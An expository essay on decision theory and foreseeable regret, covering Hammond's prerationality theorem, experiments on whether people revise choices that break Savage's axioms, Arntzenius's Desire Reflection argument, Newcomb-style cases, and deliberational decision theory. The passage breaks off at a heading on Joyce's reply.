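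The economist Peter Hammond has tried to show that a person who breaks Savage's principle will make mistakes like the car buyer's. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he calls a consequence predictably regrettable if it results from a mistake that should have been apparent before the choice. His definition excludes the bad luck measured by Savage's minimax regret rule and the unpleasant feelings that regret theory adds to outcomes.

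In his model, a consequence can be a definite outcome or a lottery over outcomes. In every finite set of available consequences, some may be regrettable, but at least one must not be. An agent prefers x to y if y is regrettable when only x and y are available. If neither is regrettable, she is indifferent between them.

The agent makes her choices in decision trees. A tree has points where she chooses a branch, points where chance selects one with known probabilities, and points where an uncertain event, such as the result of a horse race, determines what happens next. Each path ends in a consequence. Her preferences are "prerational" if there is a way of behaving in every finite tree such that, from every point in the tree, her behaviour from then on leads to all the consequences that are not regrettable among those she can still reach, and to no others.

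Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both the independence axiom and a slightly strengthened sure-thing principle. Completeness follows from the set-up, since every pair of options must include at least one that is not regrettable. Small decision trees are enough to show where the other conditions come from.

**Transitivity.** Suppose the agent prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When all three are available, at least one of them is not regrettable. Consider a tree where she can either take y at once or move on to a choice between x and z. If she moves on, she will take z because she prefers it to x, so she never ends up with x. But by assumption her behaviour can lead to any consequence that is not regrettable, so x must be regrettable. In the same way, a tree that ends in a choice between x and y shows that y is regrettable,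 and one that ends in a choice between y and z shows that z is. This contradicts the assumption that at least one of the three is not regrettable.

Let L, M and N be lotteries, and let p be a probability greater than zero. The independence axiom requires an agent who prefers L to M to also prefer "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N". Suppose she faces a tree in which chance moves first, giving her N with probability 1 − p and a choice between L and M with probability p. If she reaches the choice, she must take L. Taking L gives her the first mixture as seen from the start of the tree, and taking M gives her the second. Her behaviour must also avoid consequences that are regrettable as judged from the start, so she must prefer the first mixture.

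**The sure-thing principle.** The argument is the same, except that an uncertain event replaces the chance move.

The probability p must be greater than zero. If p could be zero, both mixtures would be N, so the agent would have to be indifferent between them. By the same argument, she would then be indifferent between L and M, and nothing would ever be regrettable. Hammond therefore allows no branches with zero probability.

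Prerational preferences need not maximise expected utility. Someone might always choose the option with the lowest risk of death, and use the chance of winning a prize only to break ties. Her preferences meet every condition of the theorem, but no single scale of utility can represent them, because no prize would compensate her for even the smallest extra risk. To exclude such preferences, Hammond adds a continuity condition, under which a small enough change in probabilities cannot reverse a strict preference. With some further assumptions, he derives expected utility.

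### Starting afresh at each choice

The argument relies mainly on the assumption that an agent at any point in a decision tree in effect faces a new tree that starts there. What counts as regrettable therefore depends only on what she can still reach, not on what might have happened earlier.

Suppose someone with the popular Allais preferences draws her ticket in two stages. She first learns whether its number is above 11. If it isn't, she chooses between $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. This choice is the same whether tickets 12 to 100 would have paid $500,000 or nothing, so by Hammond's assumption she must choose the same way in both cases. Either choice leads to a mistake she could have predicted. If she takes the $500,000, then in the case where the other tickets pay nothing she has in effect picked gamble 3, though she preferred gamble 4 at the start. If she takes the risk,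 then in the case where they pay $500,000 she has in effect picked gamble 2, though she preferred gamble 1.

But she can avoid both mistakes by letting her choice depend on what the other tickets would have paid. She takes the money if they would have paid $500,000 and takes the risk if they would have paid nothing. She then gets gamble 1 in the first case and gamble 4 in the second, as she wanted at the start, and only the assumption of a fresh start rules out choosing this way.

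The assumption is plausible when only money is at stake. Once she knows that her ticket is one of the first eleven, she can no longer win the prizes on the other tickets, so they seem irrelevant to what she should do. The assumption is less plausible in an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that because his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, she should toss again. The mother can reasonably answer that he has had his chance. The earlier toss matters to her, although it has no effect on what she can still do.

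A defender of the theorem might say that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different consequences. This would make the mother's behaviour consistent, but it conflicts with an assumption of the proof. Hammond assumes that any consequence can come at the end of any path in a decision tree, so he would have to allow impossible trees in which Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss although nobody has tossed a coin. The theorem will therefore mainly persuade people who already agree that what might have happened is irrelevant, and many people with Allais preferences do not.

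Hammond's trees also build in an answer to Newcomb's problem. The natural tree starts with an uncertain event, whether the closed box is full, and then the agent chooses. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, so by the sure-thing principle she should take both boxes. An evidential decision theorist will object to this tree because her credence that the box is full depends on which option she considers, whereas in Hammond's trees the probabilities of earlier events do not vary with later choices.

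### Which axioms people would regret breaking

Hammond says that his own approach concerns regrettable consequences, while Gilboa's concerns regrettable axioms. In *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010), Gilboa treats the person who made the choice as the final judge of whether it was rational. Theorists usually regard transitivity as more fundamental than independence, but Gilboa thinks that evidence about people's reactions should settle which is more fundamental, and that the answer may vary with education, profession or culture.

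He wants the definition to help theorists decide what to do when people break an axiom. If people regret breaking it once they understand the analysis, teaching them the axiom will improve their choices by their own standards. If they don't, they will probably go on breaking it, and theorists should change the theory instead.

The analysis a person hears could include Hammond's proof. If she accepts its assumption of a fresh start, she has a reason to regret her Allais preferences. But she can understand every step of the proof and still keep those preferences if she rejects the assumption.

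### Experiments in which people could revise their choices

In an early test in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them break axioms, discussed the conflicts with them, and let them change their answers. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the Allais problem and a related one by Daniel Ellsberg, then showed them arguments for and against their choices. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few of Slovic and Tversky's subjects revised their answers.

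That result came from a small group making hypothetical choices. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people who had a financial incentive to choose according to their real preferences. They also found that people kept breaking the sure-thing principle after hearing the case for it.

In these experiments, subjects heard about an axiom only in connection with particular choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck first found out which general rules people wanted to follow. They recruited 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them rules for choosing between lotteries, drawn with coloured circles instead of formulas. For each rule, a subject decided whether to let it determine her choices or to choose for herself. If she adopted transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, her choice between A and C would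 automatically be A. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six were their opposites, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A".

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries. Earlier research suggested that most of these choices would lead them to break the axioms. Finally, each subject saw every conflict between her rules and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither. Any of her decisions, original or revised, could determine her payment.

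Subjects adopted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. Those who had adopted an axiom did not follow it more often than those who had not. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, which tested the independence axiom and its opposite. The table shows what people did when they saw a conflict.

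| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Left as they were | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
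| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Subjects in such experiments may change their answers to please the experimenter. The opposites of the axioms provide a check on this, because subjects saw them in the same form and with the same neutral wording as the axioms. When subjects made their rules and choices consistent, they did so by changing their choices 79% of the time if the rule was an axiom, but only 36% of the time if it was an opposite. Pressure from the experimenter would have affected both, so it cannot explain the whole difference.

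The evidence is much weaker for the independence axiom, which the popular Allais answers break. In the laboratory, reactions to independence and to its opposite did not differ significantly. Online, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers from less attentive participants, and online participants did adopt independence three times as often as its opposite. But the online revisions give no sign that people changed their choices because independence itself appealed to them.

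The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with independence, 36% of those with below-average scores changed their choices and 17% gave up the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% gave up the axiom. People who were less sure of their own reasoning may have deferred to the axiom. These results are not evidence that more careful thinkers are more likely to accept independence.

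Leaving a conflict alone also doesn't show that a person stands by her choices. The dominance rule is to choose one lottery over another if it gives a better chance of beating any given sum of money. Ninety percent of subjects adopted this rule, more than adopted any other axiom, and it is hard to think of a reason to break it. Yet they left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved. Some may not have understood the conflict, and others may have been tired. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, so they adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

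### The stubborn and the easily persuaded

People who don't revise their choices create a problem for the definition as well as for the experiments. Gilboa and Schmeidler admit that the definition counts someone as rational if she insists on choosing differently when the wording changes, whatever anyone tells her. Gilboa gives an even more awkward case, in which a decision theorist explains the independence axiom to two people with the popular Allais preferences. One understands it and wants to change her answer, while the other understands nothing. By the definition, the first person was irrational and the second was rational.

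Gilboa accepts this result. He does not use "rational" as praise for clever people, and if someone will never change her behaviour, theorists may as well include it in their models. He also describes a stricter standard, under which a decision is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right. The stubborn person meets only the weaker standard, that nobody can convince her she is wrong.

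This defence works if the aim is to decide what to teach. It is less helpful for judging whether a choice was good, because the definition can also class a good choice as irrational. Suppose the student from the earlier example studies for her exam, and a friend then uses the faulty dominance argument to convince her that she should not have. She now regrets studying. The friend has given her an analysis but no new information, so by the definition her decision to study was irrational, even though it was sensible.

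The obvious fix is to count only regret that comes from understanding a sound argument. Then the stubborn person who misses the point no longer passes automatically, and the student no longer fails. But this requires deciding which arguments are sound, and that is what the two sides disagree about in Newcomb's problem. Committed one-boxers and two-boxers have heard each other's arguments many times and don't regret their choices when they hear them again, so both are rational by Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition.

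## Regret that can be foreseen before choosing

Committed one-boxers may not regret their choice when they hear the case for two-boxing again, but they can predict that once they see inside the closed box, they will think they would have had more money if they had taken both boxes. This is true whatever the closed box holds. Arntzenius argues that this counts against evidential decision theory. He calls his rule against foreseeable regret "Piaf's maxim", after Édith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien".

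Jill violates the maxim if it is taken literally, because she was certain to regret giving John drug A. But she satisfies the narrower principle that Arntzenius uses in his argument, which concerns how desirable the agent expects each particular option to look later.

### Belief Reflection and Desire Reflection

Arntzenius models his principle on one about belief, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed. Under Belief Reflection, an agent's present credence in a proposition X should equal the credence she expects to have in it later:

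Cr₁(X) = E₁(Cr₂(X))

Cr₁ and Cr₂ are her credences at the earlier and later times. E₁ is an average over the later credences she might have, weighted by how probable she now thinks each is. For the traveller with the train ticket, this average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2, which is her present credence that the meeting will move.

Desire Reflection is the same requirement for desires. If Des₁(X) and Des₂(X) are how desirable the agent finds X at the two times, all things considered, then:

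Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Neither principle is plausible for every change of mind. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Desire Reflection* that someone who knows a blow to the head will make her believe tomorrow that the Earth is flat should not start believing it today. Changes of taste are less of a problem than they seem, because Arntzenius allows a person to like bananas more than oranges today and know that she will like oranges more tomorrow. But she would violate Desire Reflection if she now wanted a banana for tomorrow's lunch and knew that tomorrow morning she would want an orange for it instead.

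His case against EDT needs only Weak Desire Reflection, the weaker principle that updating on evidence should never by itself make an agent violate Desire Reflection.

### The juice stand and the better-informed friend

Arntzenius supports Desire Reflection with a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave her poorer. In his example, a woman gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside her door. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead on the day after tomorrow. She also knows that tomorrow she will be willing to pay 10 cents to switch that order back to juice. The merchant can charge her for both changes, so she pays 20 cents for the juice she was going to get anyway.

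The woman can avoid the loss by refusing the first trade, because she can foresee the second. Arntzenius admits this but still finds the foreseeable reversal deeply worrying, just as cyclic preferences seem worrying even in someone too careful for a trader to exploit. This is more an intuition than an argument. The example also doesn't bear directly on Weak Desire Reflection, since the woman learns nothing overnight that would explain why she changes her mind.

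He has a separate argument for the weak principle. Suppose an agent has a friend who started with the same credences and has the same utilities. The friend learns something relevant to her choice and may advise her, but may not tell her what he has learned. Surely she should follow the friend's advice. Her future self is like this friend if it differs from her only in having updated on more evidence. So if the agent already knows what her future self would advise, she should follow that advice now.

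### Mary's boxes

Arntzenius uses a small version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take box A alone or take boxes A and B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Mary thinks he is 90% reliable, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. The evidential values are:

- box A only: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
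- both boxes: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master reads it and pays her. During that hour, she sees what is in the boxes. By then she isn't completely sure what she typed, so she can still ask how good it would be to learn that she had typed one answer or the other.

| | Before she sees the boxes | If box A is empty | If box A holds $10 |
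|---|---|---|---|
| Box A only | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Both boxes | 2 | 1 | 11 |

If Mary follows EDT, she prefers box A alone when she types. Yet she knows that in an hour, whatever she has seen, she will hope that she typed "both". Unlike Jill, who knew only that some other drug would turn out better than drug A, Mary knows exactly which option she will wish she had chosen.

Arntzenius suggests a variant that doesn't depend on Mary's faulty memory. Mary shares a bank account with Rosie, and Rosie makes the choice. Mary can then want Rosie to make a particular choice, and change her mind in the same way after seeing the boxes.

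The reversal happens because evidential values depend on conditional credences. Suppose Mary thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Her credence that box A holds $10 is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but her credence conditional on taking both boxes is only 0.1. Once she has seen the boxes, this conditional credence will be 1 if A holds the $10 and 0 if it doesn't, and she now thinks these outcomes are equally likely. So she expects her conditional credence to be 0.5 later, although it is 0.1 now.

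In general, let Iₖ stand for the possible pieces of news. The later credence she should expect to have in an outcome O, conditional on an act A, is:

Σₖ Cr(Iₖ) Cr(O | A and Iₖ)

This need not equal her present conditional credence, Cr(O | A). To get that number, she would have to weight each piece of news by its probability conditional on the act, Cr(Iₖ | A). The two sets of weights are the same for a traveller or a doctor, because buying a ticket or prescribing a drug is no evidence about the news, but they differ for Mary. With the unconditional weights, she expects the later value of box A alone to be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and that of both boxes to be 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6. With the conditional weights, she gets the original 9 and 2.

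### Why causal decision theory satisfies the weak principle

A causal decision theorist starts by listing the causal situations she might be in, which are the different ways in which outcomes could depend on her acts. In Mary's case there are two, "box A is empty" and "box A holds $10". She works out the expected utility of an act in each situation, then averages the results using her unconditional credences in the situations:

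CU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × (expected utility of A in situation K)

If q is her credence that box A holds $10, taking it alone is worth 10q and taking both is worth 10q + 1. When she sees the boxes, q changes to 1 or 0, but the payoff of each act in each situation stays the same. By Belief Reflection, her present q equals the average of its possible later values. Each act's expected later value therefore equals its present value, and she never has to predict that she will change her ranking.

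This reasoning works only if the causal situations are detailed enough. If Mary treated the whole problem as a single situation, the formula would give 9 and 2, as it does under EDT, and the reversal would return. Arntzenius concludes that causal decision theorists have a reason to describe situations in enough detail that a situation and an act together determine the outcome.

That may be impossible in a world with real chance, so he then assumes that the situation and the act settle the chances of each outcome, and that the agent knows these chances and matches her credences to them. Under these assumptions CDT satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, but the proof covers only news about the world up to the moment she acts. In James Joyce's version of CDT, the agent imagines performing an act and shifts her credence to the most similar possible worlds where she performs it. This version needs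 the further assumption that learning something does not alter how she makes the shift.

A theory can satisfy Weak Desire Reflection and still give bad advice. The student who decided not to study, because she would have more fun whether she passed or failed, used the same credence in passing for both acts, so she would never foresee her preference reversing. Arntzenius therefore adds that in ordinary cases the causal situations should not be correlated with the acts. He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are correlated with the act, because Weak Desire Reflection requires it there. A one-boxer who rejects that principle can also reject the exception.

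### Evidentialist replies

The argument against EDT has three premises:

1. Updating on evidence should not, by itself, produce a reversal of desire that the agent could foresee.
2. If EDT is right, an act is as desirable as its evidential value.
3. Mary's evidential values favour box A alone before she sees the boxes, and she knows that updating on what she sees will make them favour both.

An evidential decision theorist might reply that Mary faces a different question once she has seen the boxes. While she is typing, she wants to know which act is the better sign of money in box A. An hour later she knows what is in box A and is unsure only whether she will also get the dollar in box B. By then she has already acted, so her later ranking can't guide her choice and only reflects which news about her past she would welcome.

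Arntzenius answers that Mary still has credences and utilities after typing, so her past acts still have evidential values. He adds that similar reversals can happen before an act. He avoids such a case in his main example because EDT and CDT both favour taking both boxes once the agent has seen them, so the example would no longer distinguish the theories.

The philosopher Robert Williams grants that Mary's ranking reverses, but in *Regrets?* (2009) he doubts that this is irrational. Suppose he faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and can't remember what he did. If he cares only about money, he should hope that he took one box, since he would then expect a larger bank balance. At breakfast someone will tell him what was in the boxes, and whatever he hears, he will then hope that he took both. These hopes violate Desire Reflection, but nothing seems wrong with them.

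The argument from the better-informed friend would also apply to hope, because a future self with more information should know better what to hope for. Williams infers that the argument proves too much. Arntzenius needs a reason why the desires that guide action must satisfy reflection when hopes need not. Williams is sympathetic to the contrast Arntzenius draws between the two theories, but he doesn't think anyone has given such a reason.

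Schwarz has a counterexample without a predictor. A woman can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000, and without one she still has a 0.01% chance because of an administrative error. Buying is worth $499 on average and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should buy. Later, after forgetting whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. If she won, she will hope she didn't buy one, because then she has gained $1,000 rather than $999. If she lost, she will also hope she didn't buy one, because then she has saved a dollar. She could foresee all this before choosing, yet buying the ticket was rational.

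He argues that a sound principle would instead say that, on the assumption that an act will have a desirability of x later, it should have a desirability of x now. EDT satisfies this conditional version. Taking both boxes will have an evidential value of 11 only if Mary sees $10 in box A, and she already values taking both boxes when box A contains $10 at 11.

The lottery also shows why Arntzenius restricted his proof to news about the time before the act. If the causal situations fix only the chances of winning, a causal decision theorist who learns that she won, but not whether she bought a ticket, will rank the two acts the same way, 999 against 1,000. Her purchase could have influenced that news, whereas Mary's typing cannot influence what is in box A.

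Arntzenius could therefore limit Weak Desire Reflection to news about things that the agent cannot influence. The principle would then no longer apply to the lottery, but it would still count against EDT. However, the limit makes causal influence matter to rational desire, which evidential decision theorists deny, so they could reasonably object that the revised principle assumes the conclusion.

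### Which act to choose and which news to hope for

In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz defends another principle. If an agent prefers one act to another conditional on every possible answer to some question, she should prefer it without knowing the answer. He finds this a persuasive reason to take both boxes. By "prefers" he means that she thinks the act is more worth choosing, not that it would be better news. He agrees that the principle fails if acts are ranked by how good they would be as news, and takes this to show that an act's value as news is different from its choiceworthiness.

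Schwarz retells a counterexample from Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. A soldier can spend his money on a suit of armour or on drink before tomorrow's battle. Armour would greatly improve his chance of surviving, so he should buy it. But a time-traveller could tell him whether he will survive. Ahmed argues that the armour would be a waste of money if the soldier learned he would die, and unnecessary if he learned he would live. So he would prefer the drink whatever he learned, though he should buy the armour if he learns nothing.

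Schwarz doesn't share this intuition. If the soldier learns that he will die and decides not to buy the armour, he should think he'll probably die from a blow that the armour would have stopped, so he can hardly be content with that decision. If he learns that he will survive and decides to buy the armour, he should think the armour will probably have protected him, which is a good reason to keep it. Schwarz expects people to disagree about the soldier the way they disagree about Newcomb's problem. In that case the example can't persuade two-boxers to give up the principle, and the principle is equally unlikely to persuade one-boxers.

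Schwarz also considers a stronger argument for taking both boxes, based on the principle that an agent should prefer an act if she knows it is best in light of all the facts. Ahmed denies that any act is best in this sense. If an agent knew every fact, including what she was going to do, she might have no defined credences conditional on doing anything else, and EDT then couldn't compare her options. But Schwarz points out that this doesn't explain what is wrong with the principle when applied to a more ordinary question, such as whether box A is full.

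### Paying not to look

Williams wondered whether some requirement of consistency over time applies to planning but not to hoping, and Schwarz suggests one. Suppose Mary types her choice, sees the boxes, and can then pay 10 cents to change it. She would most like to type "box A" and keep that choice, but she can't carry out this plan, because once she sees the boxes she will pay to switch.

If the predictor forecasts her final choice, she does better by typing "both" at the start and saving the 10 cents. But this is worth only $2 to her, while taking box A without seeing inside is worth $9. So if she follows EDT, she should be willing to pay up to $7 to avoid seeing inside the boxes.

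This seems to conflict with a 1967 theorem in which the statistician I. J. Good argued that an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. For example, if the traveller waits to see whether the assistant asks for her mobile number, she can buy the flexible ticket if he asks and the fixed one if he doesn't. Her expected utility is then 0.2 × (−60) + 0.8 × (−51.25) = −53, compared with −58 if she buys the fixed ticket straight away.

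Mary is an exception because her decision to look is evidence about what she will see. Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* where the proof goes wrong for EDT. If Mary is certain that she will take only box A without looking, her credence that it is full is 0.9. Good's formula uses the same credence to evaluate looking. Since she would take both boxes after looking, the formula gives looking a value of 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. But if she looked and took both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box A empty, so the evidential value of looking is 2.

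Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a similar case and don't think the fee is EDT's worst problem. The agent pays to stop her later self from making a choice she now thinks is bad. She would rather commit to taking one box whatever she sees, but if she can't, paying not to look is the next best thing. Paying a small fee is reasonable if she is right to want only one box. If she is wrong, her mistake is that preference, and paying the fee is only a consequence of it.

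Refusing information looks worse when someone else would benefit from it. In Elga's (2020) play *Newcomb University*, Professor Evidentia wants her visitor, Ms. Neutra, to receive as few painful shocks as possible. Last week, a very reliable device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today, and gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she would not. Evidentia therefore prepares to shock her, since doing so would be a sign that Neutra receives only one shock in total instead of twenty. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week and offers to tell her, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears and sings. Whatever Neutra said, Evidentia would see that another shock was pointless and would not give it, which, on her view, would make it almost certain that Neutra had already received the twenty.

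Neutra is in effect the better-informed friend from Arntzenius's argument, and she advises against shooting. Elga doesn't conclude that Evidentia is irrational. One reply he mentions is that readers see the scene from the point of view of Neutra, who knows what happened last week, so they find it hard to keep in mind that Evidentia does not. He also compares Evidentia to a causal decision theorist who keeps putting his finger into specially designed electrical outlets and getting shocked. The two choices have the same structure, and Elga thinks that irrelevant details distort people's intuitions about at least one of them.

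CDT, like EDT, can recommend refusing free information. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if it expected her to look, and $2 in the white box otherwise. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she does look, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box. Under CDT, she now values that choice at only 50 cents, because looking can't change which box has money in it. So a causal decision theorist should prefer not to look.

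Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a case without a predictor. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer can only tell where it points to within one place on either side. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or one that returns $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, she learns from a glance that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand points, looking leads her to buy the losing bet, so she would do better to look away. The example relies on a disputed account of what people learn from imprecise observation, on which she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. If she could, she would work out that the hand was at the middle number.

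Ahmed and Salow also discuss people with the common Allais preferences, who may pay to avoid learning whether their lottery ticket is one of the first eleven. A critic could say that such a person wastes money by paying for a gamble she could have had for free. They mention the reply that the gamble was never really free, because she knew she would choose differently once she had the information. Mary could give the same reply about taking box A alone.

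Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case where this defence is unavailable, because no later choice depends on the information. Kidnappers toss a fair coin, and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

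John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he does pay, he may be in the second round after a green light in the first, in which case the two lights cancel out and his credence should be 0.5. Since he can't tell which round he is in, his credence conditional on paying lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although the coin has already landed and paying only makes the warning less reliable. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar.

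Isaacs and Levinstein take this to support the philosopher David Lewis's complaint that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". They acknowledge that their calculation rests on a disputed view about evidence and memory loss. Some philosophers hold that seeing red now tells John only that at least one of the lights is red. On that view, paying doesn't lower his credence that he will be tortured, so EDT gives him no reason to pay.

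## Decisions regretted as soon as they are made

Mary's preferences reversed only after she saw inside the boxes, but in other cases an agent regrets her choice as soon as she knows what she has decided. The best-known case is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in their 1978 defence of CDT. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death goes to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on very reliable predictions of where each person will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he survives only if he is in the city not listed for him.

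*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* explains why he can't settle on either city. If his credence that the book names Damascus is above one half, CDT endorses going to Aleppo. But he regards being in Aleppo as strong evidence that his appointment is there, so once he believes he is about to leave, Damascus looks safer. If he then decides to stay, Aleppo looks safer again.

### Ratifiable options

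Neither of the man's options is ratifiable. For a causal decision theorist, option A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

Σₛ P(s | she decides on A) u(A, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | she decides on A) u(B, s)

An act A is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected value under the credences the agent would have after deciding on A. EDT uses a different set of credences to evaluate each act. In Newcomb's problem, a woman who is sure she will take one box values doing so at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she is sure she will take both, she values taking one at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

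Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, calls it an equilibrium concept, meaning that an agent who settles on a ratifiable option has no reason to move away from it. Jeffrey used it to defend EDT in Newcomb's problem, but causal decision theorists soon adopted it too. According to *Back to ratificationism?*, adding a ratifiability constraint to CDT was a popular response in the early 1980s to cases where choosing an option reveals that it is bad. But if only ratifiable options are permissible, the man in Damascus may neither stay nor go.

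### The psychopath button

Death in Damascus is symmetrical, so few people have a firm view about which city the man should choose. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published less symmetrical cases as counterexamples to CDT. In one, which Arntzenius retells with numbers, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead unless he is one of them.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
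|---|---|---|
| He presses | −100 | 10 |
| He doesn't press | 0 | 0 |

Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01. But he thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press such a button, so his credence is 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0 conditional on not pressing. Under CDT, the value of pressing is:

- before he decides: 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9
- once he is sure he will press: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89

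(Arntzenius's paper mistakenly prints −80 for the second value.) Not pressing is worth 0 throughout. So Johnny decides to press and immediately wishes he had decided not to. If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing then looks better by 10.

Many people think Johnny obviously shouldn't press. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about it, and he can see why a causal decision theorist might say that Johnny should ignore what pressing would reveal about him, just as a two-boxer ignores what her choice reveals about the closed box. He objects to CDT because Johnny will foreseeably regret his decision whichever way he decides, and he has already used foreseeable regret against EDT. An evidential decision theorist values pressing at −89 from the start, so he doesn't press. He won't regret this, provided that he still has well-defined credences conditional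 on pressing after he has ruled it out.

### Deliberating to equilibrium

Arntzenius's solution, deliberational decision theory, builds on a model of deliberation by Skyrms. The agent has a credence about which act she will end up performing, and she revises it as she thinks:

1. She works out the causal expected utility of each act, using her current credences.
2. She averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will perform the act. Skyrms calls the result the status quo.
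3. She raises her credence in acts that are worth more than the status quo and lowers it in acts that are worth less, without jumping straight to certainty.
4. She adjusts her credences about the world to fit. The natural way is to keep her credences conditional on each act fixed.
5. She repeats these steps until nothing changes.

Johnny's starting credences imply only a 1 in 90 chance that he will press, since 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.01. Pressing looks better than the status quo, so he becomes more confident that he will press. This makes him more confident that he is a psychopath, which lowers the value of pressing.

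| Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/90 (about 0.01) | 0.01 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 5.05 |
| 10/99 (about 0.10) | 1/11 (about 0.09) | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | −9.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

He stops in the third row, where pressing and not pressing are equally good. If c is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 110c, which is zero when c is 1/11. Dividing by 0.9 gives a credence of 10/99 that he will press. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but with those credences pressing would still be worth 1, so Johnny would go on deliberating.)

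An equilibrium always exists if the agent has finitely many acts and situations to consider and her way of revising her credences involves no sudden jumps. Arntzenius derives this from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. When a problem has several equilibria, he holds that an ideally rational person will be in the one with the highest utility. He doesn't think such a person would go through the steps of revising her credences, because she would never have had the wrong ones.

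Johnny can't press the button to degree 10/99, so Arntzenius has to explain what it means to end deliberation there. Game theorists speak of "mixed decisions", in which a player performs certain acts with certain probabilities. A player could make one by setting a chance device, such as a roulette wheel, and obeying it, but people rarely have one to hand, and an agent who did would face a different decision, because every setting would be a further option. Arntzenius tentatively proposes that to make a mixed decision is simply to have certain credences about one's own acts at the end of rational deliberation. Decision theory then evaluates those credences rather than the acts, which he admits is odd, "to say the least".

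The proposal satisfies Piaf's maxim only while Johnny is undecided. If he ends up pressing the button, his credence that he is a psychopath will jump to 0.9, and he will regret pressing it as much as he would have without deliberating. The theory also doesn't settle whether he may press it.

### Joyce's reply

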